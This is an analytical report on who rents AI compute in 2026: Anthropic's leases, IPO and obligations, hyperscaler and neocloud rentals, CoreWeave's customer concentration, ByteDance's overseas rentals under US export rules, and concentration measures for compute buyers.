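Anthropic now rents buildings and chips from different companies instead of buying a finished cloud service. Forlini describes this as Anthropic setting up its own data centers, but Anthropic owns neither the buildings nor most of the equipment. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026.

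Anthropic secures data center space and power first, because they take longer to prepare than a chip order, and commits to chips, the larger expense, when it has a better idea of what it needs. This arrangement also makes it less dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell competing AI products and could learn about its business from the compute it buys. Anthropic expects Direct to provide a growing share of its compute and to cost less in the long run, but it has not published prices that would confirm the saving.

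Anthropic leases equipment from Broadcom for five years at a time, and Forlini puts the payments at $125.2 billion before interest. Other coverage puts the Broadcom leases at $161 billion, and interest may explain some of the difference. Broadcom will also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards the leases, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

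The buildings and power expose Anthropic to risk for much longer than the chips do. Some of the power and data center agreements run for 20 years, with payments that rise annually. Several planned sites will generate electricity from natural gas, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel, with no cap on the cost. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data center company's power contract. If Anthropic needed less compute in 2032, it could decline to renew a five-year chip lease, but it might still be paying for the site and its power in the 2040s.

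Direct is easier to use because Anthropic can already run Claude on several kinds of chip. Code written for Nvidia GPUs does not run on TPUs or Trainium without changes, so most developers would have to do a lot of work before moving to a new supplier. Anthropic has built what it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that assigns each job to a chip and a cloud. It covers Trainium, TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Training a model and answering a customer's question place different demands on a chip, so the software can lower costs by sending each job to suitable hardware. It also lets Anthropic lease a building before it knows which chips will go inside.

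Anthropic told investors that the software took "years of significant investment" and made Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier. The range of chips it rents supports the claim about suppliers. How much money the software saves is not public. Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term compute in a single quarter shows that the software can't make up for a general shortage.

### Can Anthropic afford it?

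Zinner reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were roughly double its revenue in the first half of 2025 but 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026. The quarterly figures for 2026 are less steady.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72 cents |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48 cents |
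| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58 cents |

Anthropic earned about $1.72 for each dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter, down from more than $2 in the second. Coverage of the October filing repeated the company's statement that it earned more than $2, which was not true of the third quarter. Revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the two quarters, but compute costs grew by $4.3 billion, largely because of the expensive short-term rentals.

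Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It attributed the loss mainly to the short-term compute and a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for matching donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss does not mean that Anthropic was struggling to pay for compute.

Less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and most of the rest went on research and development, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Under minimum-spending contracts, running fewer experiments would leave chips idle without lowering the bill by much.

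Anthropic's customers can cut their spending far more easily than Anthropic can cut its own. Businesses that pay by usage provided about $13.1 billion of its revenue in the first half of the year, or roughly 80%, Kahn reports. Many can reduce their use or end their contracts with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic's own obligations for the 12 months after September 30 are $70.7 billion. It has been offering businesses discounts for multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which would narrow the gap.

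Anthropic also held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30, which was most of the $141 billion it had ever raised (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). It listed on the stock market on November 19. It sold shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed days earlier, and raised $81.3 billion, the most of any IPO (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*) and closed the day at just over $97, 17% above the sale price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

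With the proceeds, Anthropic had about $213 billion, before fees and its spending since September. That is three times what it owes in the first year, so a single bad year would not threaten its ability to pay, but a longer slowdown would. If revenue stayed at $17.0 billion a quarter until the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in about $288 billion over those 17 quarters and owe $451.6 billion, mostly for compute. Its cash could cover the $163 billion difference and leave about $50 billion for other costs. Those costs were about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, excluding the donation charge, so at that rate the $50 billion would cover about nine of the 17 quarters.

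Anthropic's revenue therefore has to keep growing, though not nearly as fast as it did in 2026. After September 2027, the obligations average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, compared with annualised revenue of $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. To keep these costs at half of revenue, Anthropic would need to more than triple its revenue from that level.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans to be able to pay even if growth is worse than in about 90% of the outcomes it considers likely. Anthropic has signed most of its current commitments since then and has not published the scenario it plans for, so outsiders can't check whether it could still pay in that case.

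In a slump, Anthropic could stop paying SpaceX within months and cancel any capacity that Microsoft had not delivered. It could not cancel all of its $213.8 billion of conditional or terminable commitments, because many would lapse only if a supplier failed to build. Some suppliers might fail to build in a slump, since lenders would be less willing to finance data centers if demand for AI was weak. Nearly all of these payments are due after September 2027, so eliminating them would do little to reduce the first year's bill.

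## Why do companies that own so many chips also rent them?

Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Yet Microsoft and Meta are also the largest renters after OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google began renting from SpaceX in October 2026. These companies rent mainly because they can't build data centers as fast as demand is growing, and some of that demand comes from their own cloud customers. xAI, now SpaceXAI, rented chips from Oracle in 2024, but two years later its parent company was renting chips to Anthropic and Google.

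### Who owns the chips

Companies worldwide had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, so the five hyperscalers' share was at least 14 million. Google alone held about 5 million, a quarter of the total. Almost 4 million of these were in TPUs, and the other 1 million or so were mainly in Nvidia GPUs. The other four hyperscalers have relied mostly on Nvidia. Meta had about 2.3 million H100e, so Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle must have had at least 6.7 million between them.

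Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total, or about 1 million H100e. This excludes smuggled chips and any compute they rent abroad.

The estimates also leave out the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves. Epoch AI notes that both companies make far fewer of their own chips than Google and Amazon do, so including them would change the shares only slightly.

Companies that own millions of chips can still have few to spare. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run large cloud businesses, whose customers already use many of the companies' chips. Meta had no such business at the end of 2025, but its recommender systems used a large share of its chips.

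### Why owners rent

A hyperscaler needs two to four years to build a very large data center from scratch, according to *The Hyperscaler AI Arms Race* (Christian, 2026), an analysis for the research firm TeleGeography. Neoclouds can often move faster because they take over sites that already have a large power connection and heavy cooling, such as former cryptocurrency mines. Nscale, for example, plans to install chips for Microsoft at an old bitcoin mine in Texas.

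Christian writes that a neocloud can deploy 80,000 GPUs in weeks. That is only possible if the building and its power supply are ready, and often they aren't. CoreWeave announced in November 2025 that a data center provider was delivering some of its sites late. A year later Microsoft reported delays in some of the GPU capacity it rents. By August 2026 CoreWeave also had little to offer at short notice, and its chief executive, Michael Intrator, described its capacity as "sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*).

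Microsoft and Google also rent chips to keep their cloud customers. If Microsoft can't supply a large customer, that customer may move to a rival cloud and stay there. Microsoft can avoid this by renting chips from a neocloud and passing them on to the customer. Christian says Microsoft did this for OpenAI, leasing capacity from CoreWeave and Lambda when it couldn't add GPUs fast enough for ChatGPT and GPT-4.

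Renting also lets a company spread out its payments. Suppose a data center full of chips costs $10 billion and lasts five years. A company that buys it pays $10 billion at the start, then records an expense of $2 billion a year as the equipment loses value. A company that rents the same capacity for $3 billion a year pays 50% more in total and reports $1 billion a year less profit than the owner, but it keeps most of the money for longer and avoids a $10 billion jump in capital spending. Holding on to cash matters when hyperscalers are spending $600 billion to $700 billion a year on construction and equipment, the range Christian gives for 2026.

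Prepayments reduce this advantage, because a customer that pays in advance is partly financing the construction. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave had $7.5 billion of deferred revenue, mostly money that customers had paid or owed before receiving the service, according to its quarterly report (CoreWeave, 2026). Intrator told analysts in November that most of the capital CoreWeave needs for 2027 will come from customers' prepayments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*).

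Christian also argues that renting protects hyperscalers if demand for AI weakens, because the neoclouds would be left with the aging chips. Take-or-pay contracts limit this protection. A customer with a five-year contract must keep paying for all five years, and by then the chips may have lost most of their value. The neocloud bears the risk only after the contract ends, or if the customer can't pay.

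These companies may also rent to get access to Nvidia's newest chips. Christian says that Nvidia directs many of them to neoclouds so that the biggest clouds, some of which design competing chips, don't dominate the market. Nvidia has helped neoclouds, for example by guaranteeing Nscale's rent in Texas. But CoreWeave says in its annual report that it has no long-term agreements guaranteeing supplies from its equipment suppliers, so even if Nvidia does favor CoreWeave, it has not promised to continue.

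Renting from a neocloud is unlikely to save a hyperscaler money. Wheatley reports that some of CoreWeave's bonds had yields above 16% in November 2026, while Microsoft and Google can borrow far more cheaply. CoreWeave has to cover its interest from what customers pay, but it lost $709 million in the third quarter, so customers may not be paying the full cost yet. Even so, a hyperscaler with a site, power and chips available would normally do better to finance the capacity itself. Its decision to rent suggests that it is short of at least one of those three.

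### Microsoft rents partly to supply others

Estimates of Microsoft's commitments to neoclouds range from about $60 billion to the $70.9 billion in AIStockWire's November 2026 tally. The main suppliers are CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale, IREN and Lambda. If the contracts average five years, Microsoft will pay $12 billion to $14 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. That would be enough to rent 700,000 to 830,000 H100 equivalents at $1.95 an hour each, and more at the lower prices common in long contracts.

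CoreWeave was the first of these suppliers to depend heavily on Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reported from CoreWeave's IPO filing that Microsoft provided 62% of its revenue in 2024, or about $1.2 billion. CoreWeave's annual report names Microsoft as the source of about 67% of its revenue in 2025. Microsoft's share was 72% in the first quarter, a figure some accounts give for the whole year. CoreWeave's 2025 revenue was $5.1 billion, so Microsoft paid it about $3.4 billion, nearly three times as much as the year before.

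It isn't clear how much of this capacity Microsoft kept for its own products. If Christian is right, some of it went to OpenAI, but neither company has published the amount. Microsoft may need to rent less for OpenAI now that OpenAI rents from CoreWeave directly.

### Meta rents for itself, and may start selling

Meta has signed or reportedly signed five large contracts to rent compute. It has no outside cloud customers to supply, so its rentals are better evidence that even a company with the equivalent of over 2 million H100s can be short of compute for its own work.

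| Supplier | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave (September 2025) | up to $14.2 billion, through 2031 | CoreWeave's annual report |
| CoreWeave (2026) | $21 billion | company announcement |
| Nebius | up to $27 billion | published contract value |
| Google | $10 billion over six years | press reports |
| Oracle | $20 billion | press reports, not confirmed by Meta |

The 2025 contract with CoreWeave gives Meta access to Nvidia's GB300 systems (Tomás, 2025, *CoreWeave signs $14.2 billion Meta deal to supply AI compute*). Quartz reported the further $21 billion. The Google contract also covers storage, networking and other services (ITPro, *Google strikes big win with $10 billion Meta cloud deal*), so only part of the $10 billion is for AI compute.

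AIStockWire credits Meta with $65.2 billion of contracts. CoreWeave and Nebius account for $62.2 billion of that, so the total can't include all of Meta's $10 billion contract with Google. Adding the Google contract and a still unconfirmed Oracle contract would bring Meta to about $95 billion, well ahead of Microsoft in third place.

Even so, Meta still mainly owns its chips. If its $95 billion of rental contracts last six years on average, they come to about $16 billion a year. Quartz reports that in the spring of 2026 Meta was budgeting $115 billion to $135 billion of capital spending for that year.

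Intrator expects Meta to keep building data centers and keep renting from CoreWeave. "There's just too much risk not to," he said, according to The American Bazaar. He has an interest in Meta renting, but the argument is reasonable. If one of Meta's own sites opens six months late, rented capacity could let its researchers keep working.

Meta may also start renting out its own chips. Bloomberg reported on July 1, 2026, that Meta was building a cloud business to sell its excess compute (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute*). Eight days later, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, confirmed that the company was exploring the idea (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg*). It is unconfirmed whether Meta has rented out any chips since.

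Meta can reasonably rent chips while preparing to sell compute, because it has to commit to capacity years before it knows how much it will need. It signed its 2025 contracts when it was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and much of the capacity arrives later. If its AI lab or its recommender systems then need less than expected, Meta will still have to pay its suppliers, but it could recover some of the cost by selling the surplus.

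According to SemiAnalysis, Meta could rent out whole clusters, as SpaceX does, or run AI models on its chips and charge customers for each use, as Amazon does with its Bedrock service. Only the cluster customers would be renting Meta's compute.

### xAI went from tenant to landlord

In 2024 xAI trained Grok 2 on H100s rented from Oracle. By the end of 2025 it owned most of the chips it used. After xAI merged with SpaceX in 2026, the combined company began renting out much of this capacity, first to Anthropic, on terms that either side could end at short notice, and, from October, to Google.

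SpaceX quickly became one of the largest companies renting out AI compute. Anthropic very likely paid it $5.03 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than CoreWeave's $3.66 billion in revenue from all its customers.

High prices help explain why SpaceX rented out chips it could have used for its own models. SemiAnalysis estimates that the Anthropic agreement brings in three times as much revenue per megawatt as comparable deals, and the Google agreement four times as much. A rough calculation supports the Google estimate. If the 110,000 GPUs are GB200s, they draw about 230 megawatts, and Google is paying about $48 billion a year per gigawatt, compared with an average of at least $13 billion under OpenAI's contract with Oracle.

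SpaceX has rented out more compute than its AI lab, SpaceXAI, had at the end of 2025. The Anthropic agreement covered about 540,000 H100 equivalents under its June terms, and the Google agreement adds about 280,000, for a total of about 820,000. Epoch AI estimated that SpaceXAI had 620,000 in December 2025. SpaceX must therefore have added many chips in 2026, and unless it added at least as much compute as it rented out, its own lab now has less than it did in December.

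One likely reason Google would pay SpaceX so much, despite being the largest owner of AI compute, is that most of Google's compute is in TPUs. It has only about 1 million H100e in other chips for customers whose software needs Nvidia GPUs, and the SpaceX rental would increase that by more than a quarter. Google hasn't confirmed this explanation, and it could be using the GPUs itself.

### What CoreWeave's accounts show

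CoreWeave's accounts are the clearest public record of how its customers' rentals have changed. Its largest customer provided 45% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, 36% in the second and 30% in the third. In April, Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, said no customer would represent more than 35% of sales. The largest customer's share was slightly above that in the second quarter, but it was 33% for the first nine months of the year.

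These percentages could easily mislead. CoreWeave identifies customers only by letter in its quarterly reports and warns that the letters "may represent different customers than those reported in a previous period". The largest customer in one quarter may not be the largest in the next. A customer's share can also fall when the supplier's other sales grow, even if the customer buys as much as before.

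For these reasons, *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) does not treat the Customer A with a 67% share in the third quarter of 2025 and the Customer A with a 24% share a year later as the same company. But the filings contain enough information to test whether the letters were reassigned to different customers.

| Quarter | CoreWeave's revenue | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|---|
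| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.37 billion | 67% ($0.91 billion) | under 10% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $2.08 billion | 45% ($0.94 billion) | 20% ($0.42 billion) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.58 billion | 36% ($0.93 billion) | 26% ($0.67 billion) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $3.66 billion | 24% ($0.88 billion) | 30% ($1.10 billion) |

The latest report also gives each customer's share for the first nine months of 2026. Customer A's was 33% of $8.3 billion, or $2.74 billion, and its payments in the three quarterly reports add up to the same amount. Customer B's nine-month share implies $2.16 billion and its quarters add up to $2.18 billion, a difference small enough to come from rounding. If CoreWeave had given either letter to a different company during the year, the totals probably wouldn't match.

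The letters also seem to stay the same when a report compares two dates. CoreWeave's report for the first quarter of 2026 lists the customers that owed it the most money, and for December 2025 the list includes Customers A and D but not B or C. If CoreWeave assigned new letters for each date, it would have had no reason to skip B and C.

Customer A is very likely the same company in 2025 and 2026, and it must be Microsoft, because Microsoft was the only customer to provide 10% or more of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue. Customer A paid about $910 million in the third quarter alone, which was 18% of CoreWeave's revenue for the whole year.

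Microsoft's share of CoreWeave's revenue fell from 67% to 24% in a year, but its quarterly payments fell only about 4%. Nearly all of the drop in share came from CoreWeave selling more to other companies. Microsoft's share was already falling in late 2025. It was 70% for the first nine months of that year and 67% for the full year, so it must have been roughly 60% in the fourth quarter.

Customer B is probably OpenAI, because Epoch AI is almost certain that Microsoft and OpenAI were the two customers above 10% in the first quarter of 2026. If so, OpenAI overtook Microsoft as CoreWeave's largest customer in the third quarter. Customer B's payments account for at least 40% of CoreWeave's growth over the year. Some of those payments may be for CoreWeave compute that OpenAI would once have rented through Microsoft.

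If Customers A and B are Microsoft and OpenAI, Meta provided less than 10% of CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue, or under $366 million. Meta's 2025 contract alone averages about $570 million a quarter, so CoreWeave was probably still bringing that capacity online a year after the companies signed.

CoreWeave has become less dependent on a few customers, but the two largest still provided 54% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, down from 77% in 2024. It expects a small number of customers to keep providing much of its revenue because their contracts last for years. CoreWeave had $98.8 billion of signed but undelivered business at the end of March 2026, and expected to deliver about a quarter of this more than four years later.

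Nebius's largest customer provided 33% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Sean reports, slightly more than the 30% at CoreWeave. Nebius has large contracts with Microsoft and Meta, so either could be that customer. The share could rise if Nebius delivers one company's capacity much sooner than the other's.

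## Which large buyers do the rankings leave out?

The rankings of American labs and AIStockWire's list of the largest buyers both leave out ByteDance and Nvidia. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, may now rent about as much AI compute as Google. By July 2026, Nvidia had promised cloud companies $36 billion. Both companies are far behind OpenAI and Anthropic, but either could be among the five largest renters.

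### ByteDance's rented chips

Chinese companies can't legally buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips. They need a US licence to buy the older H200, and licences reportedly allow each customer no more than 75,000. But *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* pointed out in May 2026 that there was no limit on how many chips they could use through a cloud company.

ByteDance has used this in Malaysia. In March 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud to install about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips there, in about 500 systems of 72 chips each. Nvidia's GB200 racks also hold 72 chips, so the cluster would have about 90,000 H100e. Meta's AI lab was renting roughly the same amount at the end of 2025.

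The hardware to build the cluster would cost more than $2.5 billion. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, ByteDance would pay about $1.5 billion a year in rent. Aolani had only about $100 million of hardware at the time, so the cluster was still mostly a plan.

The two companies had already worked together on a smaller scale. Tom's Hardware reports that Aolani has leased H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025, and that ByteDance was considering a cluster of over 7,000 B200s in Indonesia. According to The Decoder, Aolani told the Journal that it follows all export rules and that its customers neither own the chips nor have any claim to them. If ByteDance has no such claim, it is renting the chips in the ordinary sense.

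ByteDance also rents chips inside the United States. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a December report by the Center for Technology and Statecraft on Chinese companies' remote use of compute. The report estimates ByteDance's US rentals at the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026.

| Location | Chips | Compute | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
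| Malaysia | about 36,000 | about 90,000 H100e | planned in March 2026 |
| Indonesia | over 7,000 | about 17,000 H100e | under consideration in March 2026 |
| United States | about 60,000 (10,000–200,000) | about 150,000 H100e (25,000–500,000) | estimate for the end of 2026 |

Some of the US chips may have little to do with Chinese AI research. ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's US business, which needs compute to recommend videos.

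The same report estimates that US data centers provide only about 13% of the American chips that Chinese companies use remotely, and that ByteDance accounts for most of that share. If ByteDance accounted for all of that 13%, Chinese companies would be using a total of about 460,000 Blackwells remotely, or 1.2 million H100e, slightly more than all the chips they owned at the end of 2025. The total would be higher if other Chinese companies also rent in the US, but it is very uncertain because the range for ByteDance is wide. It may also include chips in data centers that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries built for themselves, which would not count as rented compute.

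As Rogelberg describes them, the estimates don't divide the other 87% among ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies, so any of the three named companies could be renting much more than the table shows for ByteDance.

SemiAnalysis expects Chinese investment in US data center compute to reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026, Rogelberg reports. That sum is hard to reconcile with 60,000 Blackwells, which would cost about $4 billion to install at the Malaysian price. Even 200,000 would cost only about $14 billion. SemiAnalysis may be counting several years of payments, or ByteDance may be renting more than the other estimate implies.

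Chinese companies also lease a great deal of data center space at home. According to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), China has over 24 GW of data center capacity, and its largest hyperscaler leases about a fifth of it. That is nearly 5 GW, more than twice the power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. But the leases cover buildings and power, and the capacity includes ordinary servers, so the figure doesn't show how much AI compute the company rents.

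### Why export controls allowed this

US export controls on chips apply when someone ships a chip abroad or transfers it to another holder. A company that uses a chip over the internet never receives it. If Aolani imports a chip into Malaysia and ByteDance's engineers use it from China, the chip stays in Malaysia.

The Center for a New American Security's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* described this gap in 2023, seven months after the United States introduced its main controls on AI chips. According to Nvidia, the gap was partly deliberate. A spokesman told the Journal that the rules allow companies to build clouds outside controlled countries "by design", and in December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that remote access was "a feature of the last policy". Nvidia profits from these sales, so it has an interest in saying the rules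 were meant to allow them. But Huang also told the senators that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them, which is the main argument for controlling both.

Congress has tried to extend export controls to cloud access through the Remote Access Security Act. An earlier version stalled in the Senate, but the House had passed a revised version by May 2026. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), industry groups and foreign governments worry about giving the US government such broad power over an international service, and lawmakers would have to settle when a cloud service counts as an export. A separate bill, introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

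The Commerce Department used its existing chip controls to address the problem. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security was studying how Chinese AI companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas. The release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, had drawn attention to the practice before the review.

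### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It requires an exporter to get a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data center if the exporter knows that the data center will provide "significant" compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule still controls the movement of chips, but the licence requirement now depends on who will use them.

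The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 it is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s or 300 GB200s.

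A company can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work across several sites, because the rule combines data centers that share computing work over a network. The rule also covers changes of use, so if a data center imports chips for European customers and later rents many of them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator will need a licence.

The cluster planned for ByteDance in Malaysia is about 120 times the threshold. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those social media companies use, but ByteDance wanted the Malaysian chips for AI research and for customers outside China. Exporters also now need a licence to send any advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has a US headquarters or parent.

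Even so, ByteDance won't necessarily lose access. The Bureau will decide on applications case by case, and the public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027. Data centers already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they face "future export restrictions", which would make it harder to get new chips but might not stop them from using the ones they have.

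The rule does not cover data centers in the United States, so ByteDance can keep renting there. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese companies have probably preferred to rent outside the United States because US intelligence agencies can collect information more easily there. If the rule makes renting in Southeast Asia much harder, some may accept that risk and rent in the United States.

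### Nvidia rents its own chips back

Nvidia sells chips to cloud companies and then rents some of the capacity back. One of these companies is IREN, which also rents chips to Microsoft. Nvidia has a five-year contract with IREN for about 60 megawatts, which it will use for "internal AI and research workloads", according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

Nvidia's contract with IREN is worth about $3.4 billion, a little over twice the $1.6 billion that IREN is spending on Dell systems to fulfil it. The 60 megawatts appear to be the power of the whole facility, which would leave about 37 megawatts for computing equipment. If IREN fills that capacity with GB200s, Nvidia will be renting the equivalent of about 45,000 H100s.

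Nvidia is paying about $18 million a year per megawatt of IT power, nearly twice the $9.7 million that Microsoft pays IREN. But Nvidia received rights to as many as 30 million IREN shares, valued at $793 million, in connection with supplying GPUs. Subtracting their full value would lower the price to about $14 million. Newer chips or a later contract date may explain the rest of the difference. Nvidia also recovers some of its rent through chip sales if the Dell systems contain its chips, as they presumably do.

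Nvidia had total commitments of $36 billion to AI cloud companies on July 26, 2026. If the commitments run for an average of five years, they come to about $7 billion a year, roughly what Meta's 2025 contracts would cost annually once suppliers deliver all the capacity.

Nvidia may use much less than $36 billion of compute. According to its quarterly report, the cloud companies "can unilaterally stop providing to us" and sell the capacity to other customers at higher prices. The commitments therefore partly serve to guarantee the cloud companies a customer if demand falls, while leaving them free to rent to others who will pay more when compute is scarce, as it was in 2026. This makes them a poor measure of how much compute Nvidia needs for its own research.

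### Who uses the rest of the world's compute

The five frontier labs had about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If 16 million were running worldwide, about 62% were outside those labs. If chips took longer to install and only 12 million were running, that share was closer to half.

Earlier estimates account for part of this compute. The table assumes that 16 million H100e were running.

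| Compute outside the five labs | H100e |
|---|---|
| Google's chips that DeepMind did not use | up to 1.8 million |
| Meta's chips that its AI lab did not use, many of them for recommender systems | about 0.8 million |
| Chinese companies' own chips | up to 1 million |
| Everything else | at least 6 million |

Google's figure and the Chinese figure are both upper limits, because Anthropic rented some of the chips counted for Google and some of the Chinese chips may not have been running yet. The last row is what remains after subtracting the others, so any error in the earlier estimates affects it.

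We know much less about the 6 million. Many of these chips belonged to Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and the neoclouds, which used some and rented out others. Microsoft may have needed as many as 435,000 H100e to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI suggests the chips were also used by smaller developers of language models and companies running open-weight models (which anyone can download), and for work on images, video, biology and robotics. It doesn't know how much compute Microsoft and Amazon give their own AI researchers, and it has no separate estimate for governments.

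The owners are only slightly easier to identify than the users. In the quarter ending in January 2026, companies other than the five hyperscalers accounted for just under half of Nvidia's data center revenue, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of these companies.

Reflection AI, a young AI lab, is a smaller renter with a known contract. In June 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for Nvidia GB300 chips through 2029, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. That would rent about 39,000 chips at the price Anthropic pays SpaceX, or about 18,000 at the much higher price Google pays, so Reflection would have between 45,000 and 100,000 H100e.

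The public record could still be missing a larger renter, but probably not one at CoreWeave. CoreWeave's accounts suggest that no customer except OpenAI and Microsoft was paying it more than about $1.5 billion a year. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are much larger, so a customer could spend several times that amount with one of them and still fall below the 10% threshold for disclosure.

### Could any of them be among the top five?

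Nvidia probably ranks fifth by signed contracts, behind OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Its contracts total $36 billion, which is more than AIStockWire counts for all buyers outside those four, so that tally must leave out at least some of Nvidia's spending. Google is the other main candidate for fifth place. Its contract with SpaceX runs into 2029 and would cost $25 billion to $36 billion, depending on the month it ends. Both totals could change, because Google can leave its contract early and Nvidia's suppliers can sell its capacity to someone else.

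ByteDance has a better claim to a place in the rankings if buyers are ranked by compute in use. If Aolani finished the Malaysian cluster and the central estimate of what ByteDance rents in the United States is right, ByteDance will be renting about 240,000 H100e at the end of 2026, compared with about 280,000 for Google. Microsoft was renting over 200,000 from CoreWeave alone in 2025, and Meta was probably still waiting for much of its CoreWeave capacity. ByteDance could therefore rank anywhere from third to well outside the top five, depending mainly on how much it rents in the United States.

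No Chinese company is likely to be close to the top two. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that China's total AI capital spending will reach $139 billion in 2026, about 15% to 20% of the US level. That figure excludes overseas rentals, but one company would have to spend the equivalent of more than a third of China's total on rent to match OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget.

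## Is the buying of compute becoming more concentrated?

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, up from about 11% a year earlier, so by that measure buying has become more concentrated. Their share varies widely by measure, and they hold 89% of the value of the contracts AIStockWire counted in November 2026.

### Four measures, four answers

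Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A market with one firm has an HHI of 10,000 (100²), and a market with ten equal firms has an HHI of 1,000. In their 2023 merger guidelines, US antitrust agencies classify markets with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Measure | Combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic | HHI |
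|---|---|---|
| Compute used by five frontier labs, end of 2025 | 48% | about 2,220 |
| Compute rented by those five labs, end of 2025 | 95% | about 4,700 |
| Signed contracts, November 2026 | 89% | about 4,030 |
| All working AI compute, end of 2025 | 18–24% | probably below 1,300 |

The first row uses Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI, in that order:

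28.45² + 25.84² + 19.42² + 16.26² + 10.04² ≈ 2,220

The HHI of 2,220 is above 1,800, but with only five firms the index can't fall below 2,000, which it reaches when all five are the same size. The labs were therefore fairly evenly matched. Epoch AI picked these five because they probably had the most compute, and a longer list would give a lower HHI. Adding a sixth lab with 500,000 H100e would reduce it to about 1,950. Errors in the estimates matter less than the number of labs included. If DeepMind had 2.55 million H100e, the top of its 90% interval, the HHI would rise only to about 2,450.

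Most of the compute at DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI belongs to their parent companies. If only rented chips are counted, OpenAI and Anthropic account for nearly all of the total, and the HHI, a measure of concentration, is more than twice as high as when owned chips are included.

The contract tally gives a similar result. OpenAI has 46.5% of the $1.57 trillion total, Anthropic 42.8%, Microsoft 4.5% and Meta 4.2%:

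46.5² + 42.8² + 4.5² + 4.2² ≈ 4,030

The remaining 2% is too small to change the answer.

Only part of the HHI for all working AI compute can be calculated, because there are no good estimates for most users other than the five labs. The five labs contribute between 330 and 580 points, depending on the world total. If none of those other users had more compute than OpenAI, the full HHI was at most about 1,300.

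### Why the contract tally gives such a high share

AIStockWire can count only contracts that a company has announced or described in a filing, so its tally is more likely to include OpenAI's and Anthropic's enormous deals than a startup's rental of a few hundred chips, which usually goes unannounced. The tally also misses some large buyers. Adding Nvidia's $36 billion of commitments and roughly $30 billion of Meta's reported contracts would lower OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share to 86%.

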